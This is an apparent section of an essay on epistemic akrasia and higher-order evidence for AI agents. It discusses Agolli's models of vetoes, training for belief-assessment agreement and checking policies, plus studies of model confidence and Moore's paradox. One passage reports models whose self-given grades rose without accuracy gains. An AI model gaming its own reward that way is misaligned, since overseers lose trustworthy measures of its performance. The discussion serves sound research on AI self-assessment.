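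Suppose an agent reads a program's source code to check for a flaw, reaches a conclusion, and is then warned that its reasoning may be unsound. If the agent keeps its belief while judging that it is not justified in holding it, philosophers call this *epistemic akrasia*. The source code is the agent's *first-order evidence*, which bears directly on whether the flaw exists. The warning is *higher-order evidence*, which bears on whether the agent's reasoning was sound.

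Higher-order evidence differs from most reasons for doubt. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Higher-Order Evidence* contrasts it with learning that a red light is shining on a wall that looks red. Someone who learns this can no longer trust the wall's appearance, but can still think their first response to it was sensible. The evaluator's warning, however, makes the agent doubt whether the code ever supported its conclusion. The warning gives no reason for doubt to another agent that reached the same conclusion by a more reliable method.

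An agent that judges one of its beliefs unjustified can resolve the conflict by giving up either the belief or the judgment. Giving up the belief is the natural rule for a self-correcting agent, and a developer could enforce it with what Agolli calls a *veto*, which withdraws every conclusion that the agent's self-assessment rejects. But because giving up the judgment would also resolve the conflict, even someone who thinks that akrasia (holding a belief one judges unjustified) is always irrational need not accept the veto.

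### Three answers to the conflict

The case for giving up the belief is easiest to see with people. Christensen's *Epistemic Akrasia* describes Anya, a junior doctor who works out the right dose of a drug and then learns that she has been awake for 30 hours. She knows that she often miscalculates when tired. Christensen thinks she should lose confidence in the dose, even though the patient's chart supports it, because the news makes her answer less likely to be accurate.

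The philosopher Sophie Horowitz argues that keeping such a belief would permit absurd reasoning. Suppose the security agent receives warnings about 20 conclusions and keeps them all. Since it still believes that all 20 flaws exist, it can infer that it was right all 20 times and that the warnings don't apply to it. An agent that was wrong every time could reason the same way, which is called *bootstrapping*. Many philosophers rule this out with a principle called *Independence*, which requires the agent to assess a warning without relying on the reasoning that the warning casts doubt on.

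But Christensen does not think that akrasia is always irrational. He imagines a student, Chitra, whose professors have convinced her that past experience never gives rational support to a belief, although beliefs based on it are generally accurate. She is confident that her sandwich will nourish her, as all her previous ones did, but she also believes that this confidence is irrational. Her professors' theory is false, but Christensen thinks she has good reason to accept it. He thinks she should still remain confident that the sandwich will nourish her, because her self-criticism, unlike Anya's, gives her no reason to expect that she is wrong.

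This distinction also applies to some of the models that Sokol and colleagues persuaded to give up basic facts. These models first conceded that they could not independently verify their own reasoning. That concession gives no particular reason to expect an error about the shape of the Earth, so on Christensen's view a model could accept that it cannot verify its reasoning and still keep its belief.

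In Titelbaum, in *Rationality’s Fixed Point*, the argument runs in the other direction, from the claim that akrasia is always irrational to the conclusion that false beliefs about what rationality requires are irrational too. Applied to the security agent, it goes as follows:

1. Suppose that the agent's situation requires it to believe that the flaw exists, but also allows it to believe rationally that this belief is forbidden.
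2. If the agent doesn't believe in the flaw, it lacks a belief that rationality requires.
3. If it does believe in the flaw, it is akratic, and therefore irrational.
4. The agent is irrational either way, so its situation cannot have allowed the self-criticism.

If the code still requires the belief after the warning, the believer should drop the self-criticism and keep the belief. But the argument doesn't establish that the code still requires it, so someone who thinks the warning removed the requirement can accept every step and conclude that the belief should be given up. However, Titelbaum holds that when two equally informed people disagree, the one who evaluated the evidence correctly should not change their view, which suggests he would treat a mistaken warning similarly.

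Titelbaum also limits his conclusion to truths about rationality that one can know by reasoning alone. If the agent wrongly thinks it misread a line of code, it has made an ordinary factual mistake, which may be rational. His argument depends on akrasia always being irrational, which Chitra's case puts in doubt. Titelbaum would have to say that she reasons badly by believing her professors, however expert they seem.

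On *level-splitting* views, the agent can rationally keep both attitudes, because the code justifies the belief in the flaw and the warning justifies the self-criticism. Maria Lasonen-Aarnio supports this view by raising a problem for the claim that warnings override other evidence. If the rule is to believe what the evidence supports unless there is a credible warning against doing so, a further warning could make the agent doubt that it is applying this rule correctly. The rule would then need another exception, and so on. The regress stops only if some rule applies regardless of warnings, but then the simpler rule of believing what the evidence supports could also apply regardless of them.

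Brian Weatherson defends level-splitting with a case about action, which Titelbaum quotes. Frances rightly believes that she may lie to prevent a murder, until brilliant professors convince her that lying is always wrong. A man with an axe then asks where her flatmate is. Weatherson thinks she should lie and should also believe that lying is wrong. Titelbaum replies that any reason to believe the professors is equally a reason to do what they recommend. One could similarly object that any reason to accept the evaluator's warning is also a reason to doubt the flaw.

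The disagreement is partly about whether a false belief about rationality can itself be rational. Hawthorne, Isaacs and Lasonen-Aarnio point out in *The Rationality of Epistemic Akrasia* that rational akrasia must involve a false belief. If the agent is rational to believe in the flaw, its judgement that this belief is irrational must be false. Level-splitters accept that misleading evidence can make such a judgement rational, but Titelbaum denies it.

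### Why deferring looks like the best policy

Even if the security agent remains justified in believing in the flaw, that doesn't settle how it should respond to warnings. An agent that can't tell mistaken warnings from accurate ones must either keep all the conclusions that draw warnings or give them all up. Giving them all up works better when most warnings are right. This is the best argument for the veto, because it doesn't depend on settling what rationality requires in a particular case.

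Lasonen-Aarnio makes a similar argument, although she thinks the belief may remain justified. As Agolli explains, she criticises people who keep such beliefs for their general tendency to hold on whatever the warning. It would be better to give up beliefs only when the warning is accurate, but she considers this "not normally humanly feasible", because people would have to be sensitive to errors they had failed to detect.

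Agolli illustrates the argument with 1,000 conclusions, each of which has drawn a warning. Nine in ten warnings are accurate, so 900 of the conclusions are *ill-founded* and 100 are *well-founded*, meaning the reasoning behind them was sound. Keeping a well-founded conclusion scores +1, keeping an ill-founded one scores −1, and giving one up scores 0. An agent that keeps every conclusion scores 100 − 900 = −800, while one that always defers to the warnings gives up every conclusion and scores 0.

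### When the self-assessment knows less than the agent

The argument for deferring assumes that an agent has no sensitivity to errors that its self-assessment misses. Agolli thinks this assumption can be false for an AI agent. Suppose the agent has an internal signal, such as a level of confidence, that affects which conclusions it keeps under challenge but that its self-assessment cannot use. The signal is present for 95% of the well-founded conclusions and 5% of the ill-founded ones. An agent that keeps only the conclusions with the signal keeps 95 well-founded and 45 ill-founded ones, and scores +50.

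In general, let $\pi$ be the share of warned conclusions that are well-founded, $v$ the value of keeping one of these, and $w$ the cost of keeping an ill-founded one. Following the signal is better than deferring when

$$\frac{P(\text{signal} \mid \text{well-founded})}{P(\text{signal} \mid \text{ill-founded})} > \frac{(1-\pi)\,w}{\pi\, v}$$

In the example, the left side is 19 and the right side is 9, so the condition is met, but it is demanding. If the signal were present in 85% of the well-founded cases and 15% of the ill-founded ones, following it would score 85 − 135 = −50, and the agent would do better to defer. A signal that errs equally often in both directions is worth following only if it is right more often than the warnings.

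So far, the self-assessment might only repeat the evaluator's warning. Agolli therefore also bases it on separate information, such as the result of an imperfect check on the disputed inference. This result doesn't affect which conclusions the agent keeps.

| Signal | Check | Well-founded | Ill-founded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present | Favourable | 38 | 1 |
| Present | Not favourable | 57 | 44 |
| Absent | Favourable | 2 | 19 |
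| Absent | Not favourable | 3 | 836 |

The self-assessment is based only on the result of the check. It approves the 60 conclusions with a favourable result because 40 of them are well-founded, and rejects the other 940 because only 60 of them are. It is therefore right about 40 well-founded conclusions and 880 ill-founded ones, or 920 out of 1,000.

A veto changes the outcome only when the self-assessment rejects a conclusion the agent would otherwise keep. This happens in the 101 cases in the second row, and the self-assessment is wrong in 57 of them. With the veto, the agent keeps 38 well-founded conclusions and one ill-founded one, so its score falls from 50 to 37. The self-assessment's high accuracy comes mostly from the 836 ill-founded conclusions in the last row, which the agent would have dropped anyway.

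The result depends on the scoring. The veto removes 57 good conclusions and 44 bad ones, so it becomes the better policy once a bad conclusion is weighted more than about 1.3 times as heavily as a good one. The scoring also forces the agent to either keep or drop a conclusion. With all the information in the table, an agent could instead give the 101 disputed conclusions a probability of about 56%. Agolli acknowledges that a probability this low need not justify outright belief.

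Agolli also derives a condition that doesn't depend on the scoring. Relying only on the self-assessment is certain never to discard a conclusion worth keeping if the signal adds nothing to the information the self-assessment already has:

$$P(\text{sound} \mid \text{signal, assessment}) = P(\text{sound} \mid \text{assessment})$$

If this fails, then for some choice of $v$ and $w$, following the self-assessment makes the agent discard a conclusion it should keep. Yamin and colleagues applied a test of the same form to medical diagnoses and found that models' actions contained information about patients that their stated probabilities left out. This makes the kind of gap Agolli describes more plausible, but the test concerned the patient's condition rather than the soundness of the model's reasoning, and no evaluator had challenged the models.

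### Why training for agreement can make an agent worse

Instead of using a veto, a developer could reward an agent whenever its beliefs and self-assessments agree, and let training determine which of them changes. Agolli's second case shows the problem with this. An auditing agent finds two ledger entries with the same identifier and concludes that a company paid one invoice twice. But separate payments in this ledger can have the same identifier, and nothing else in the records supports the conclusion. The agent correctly judges the conclusion unjustified but continues to believe it. The conflict looks the same as the security agent's, but in this case the agent should give up the belief.

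The auditing agent could earn the reward either by dropping its belief or by learning to approve, in its self-assessment, whatever it keeps, which Agolli calls an *echo*. Agolli compares two groups of 1,000 warned conclusions to show that the conflict alone can't determine the right repair. In each group, 100 conclusions are well-founded, and the agent keeps 140 but rejects all 1,000 in its self-assessment. The groups differ only in how many of the 140 are well-founded.

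| | 95 of 140 well-founded | 45 of 140 well-founded |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's score before any repair | +50 | −50 |
| Agent's score with a veto | 0 | 0 |
| Correct self-assessments before any repair | 900 | 900 |
| Correct self-assessments with an echo | 950 | 850 |

The veto makes the agent worse in the first group and better in the second, and the echo has the opposite effect on the self-assessment. But the agent's choices, its self-assessments and the accuracy of the warnings are the same in both groups, so a developer has to find out which conclusions were well-founded before choosing a repair.

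Forcing agreement can also remove useful information. In the earlier example, the agent kept 140 conclusions but rejected 101 of them in its self-assessment. Of those 101, 44 were ill-founded, compared with only one of the 39 it approved. If the self-assessment had always matched the agent's conclusions, it could not have separated these groups. Conflict can also become more common as an agent improves. For example, if the auditing agent used to miss the problem with the identifiers in its self-assessment and now detects it, the agent has a conflict that it didn't have before.

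The evidence from real models is indirect, because Agolli found no study that trained models for agreement between their beliefs and self-assessments. In research Agolli cites, models were rewarded according to the grades they gave their own work, and the grades rose without a matching gain in accuracy. In another study, a model's performance suddenly collapsed after prolonged training on its own majority vote. By contrast, when Yang and Jia trained models to retract more of their errors, they rewarded verdicts that matched the facts rather than the model's answer.

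### Using criticism to decide what to check

Agolli proposes a principle called *Comparative Authority*, under which an agent that keeps a conclusion its self-assessment rejects has a reason to check the conclusion, but not automatically a reason to withdraw it. Under this principle, a developer should let the self-assessment force withdrawals only if there is evidence that this makes the agent better at telling sound reasoning from defective reasoning among the conclusions it would otherwise keep.

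To show the value of checking, Agolli supposes that the agent must also decide which of its 140 conclusions to report. Reporting a well-founded conclusion scores +1, and reporting an ill-founded one scores −1. A check costs 0.2, always reveals whether the reasoning was sound, and stops any ill-founded report. The scores for reporting are then:

| Policy | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Report everything unchecked | 95 − 45 | 50 |
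| Check everything | 95 − (0.2 × 140) | 67 |
| Check only what the self-assessment rejects | 37 + 57 − (0.2 × 101) | 73.8 |

The agent's self-assessment made it perform worse when used to veto conclusions, but is useful for choosing which ones to check. This depends on checks being reliable and carrying a small penalty. If the penalty were more than about 0.44 per check, the agent would do better to report the disputed conclusions unchecked.

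In the security case, the agent could keep its belief and use it in further analysis, but mark the finding as contested and ask for independent verification before anyone acts on it. Agolli argues that criticism can have more authority over what an agent asserts and does than over what it believes. A warning might be a decisive reason to delay an irreversible action but not a good enough reason to drop the conclusion.

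In the longer term, a developer could repair the self-assessment by giving it the information it lacks, either the signal itself or a record of how often the conclusions that the agent kept after warnings proved sound. In the example, the self-assessment would then approve all 140 conclusions, and the agent could keep them without conflict. This would not be bootstrapping, because the record would come from comparing the agent's conclusions with independently established facts. But the self-assessment would still need its own checks, or it could end up just repeating the agent's conclusions.

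### Whether real models are like Agolli's agent

Agolli's example shows that an agent could do well by keeping beliefs it judges unjustified, but not that any existing model does. For that, a model would need a signal that distinguishes sound reasoning from defective reasoning even after a credible warning. The signal would have to affect which conclusions the model keeps without being available to its self-assessment. Agolli acknowledges that no study has measured a signal of sound reasoning in a real model, let alone shown that one meets the other conditions.

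The closest evidence is that probes can detect wrong answers better than the model's own assessment can, and that models resist contrary advice when their confidence is above a threshold. Both results concern whether an answer is correct, which doesn't settle whether it is justified, because bad reasoning can produce a correct answer and sound reasoning from misleading inputs can produce a false one. A signal of correctness would therefore favour keeping lucky guesses. Probes trained on one dataset also work poorly on others.

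Other results in earlier sections cast doubt on using confidence as the signal. Gemma became more confident in an answer just because it could see that the answer was its own, and the confidence of some reasoning models was almost unrelated to whether they were right. If such a model kept its confident answers despite a reliable evaluator's warnings, it would usually have no good reason to, and the argument for deferring would still apply. That argument assumes the warnings have a good record, so it doesn't support giving way to a user who just asks "are you sure?"

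Agolli proposes looking for the signal by testing models on investigations whose soundness researchers already know. Some would reach true conclusions by bad reasoning, and others would reach false conclusions by good reasoning from misleading inputs. The researchers would vary whether each warning was correct, how good its source's record was and how forcefully the source expressed it. They would then take the conclusions that had received a warning and that the self-assessment rejected, and measure how much more often the signal appeared when the reasoning was sound than when it was defective.

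It is also unclear whether a model that writes "the function has a flaw" and "my analysis doesn't justify that" has two conflicting attitudes or is just responding to two different prompts. *Moore's paradox* is a related puzzle about sentences such as "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is", which can be true but are absurd to assert. Titelbaum notes that an akratic person could easily arrive at a similar thought: "x, but it's irrational for me to believe x."

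Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Assertion and Belief*, tested whether 12 models recognise the paradox. The models accepted these sentences less often than ordinary ones but more often than outright contradictions, as people do. They accepted such a sentence much more often when a fictional speaker was reading its first half from a worksheet instead of asserting it. With reasoning switched on, this raised acceptance by 53 percentage points, compared with 6 for an ordinary sentence.

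But the models don't seem to have worked this out by considering Robin's beliefs. When the researchers asked them what a speaker with given evidence and beliefs could say, and separately what evidence and beliefs might lie behind a given sentence, the two sets of answers didn't match. The models' reasoning suggested they were recalling a rule about the paradox, and Claude Haiku 5.5 and the Qwen models mentioned Moore by name in more than 89% of their reasoning texts.

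Zheng and colleagues tested how models judge another speaker's sentences, not what the models believe. Still, if a model has learned that such sentences sound wrong, it may avoid writing "p, but I have no good reason to believe p" even when it would assert each half separately. Its failure to write such a sentence would then be poor evidence that its beliefs agree with its judgments about whether they are justified.

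Agolli suggests looking at what each attitude does. A belief in the flaw should serve as a premise in the agent's later reasoning and guide its actions, while the self-criticism should affect how the agent reports the finding and whether it asks for a check. Researchers could also test whether the two have separate causes. If so, changing the signal while keeping the warning fixed should change the agent's willingness to keep its conclusion but not its self-assessment. Changing the evaluator's record while keeping a strong signal fixed should change only the self-assessment.

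"Akrasia" would be the wrong word if the model's two statements were outputs of two processes rather than attitudes of one agent, or if they were inconsistent expressions of a single attitude, as they might be if the model failed this test. Agolli argues that the objections to the veto and to training for agreement would still apply to two processes, because the objections depend only on how well each process detects errors that the other misses.
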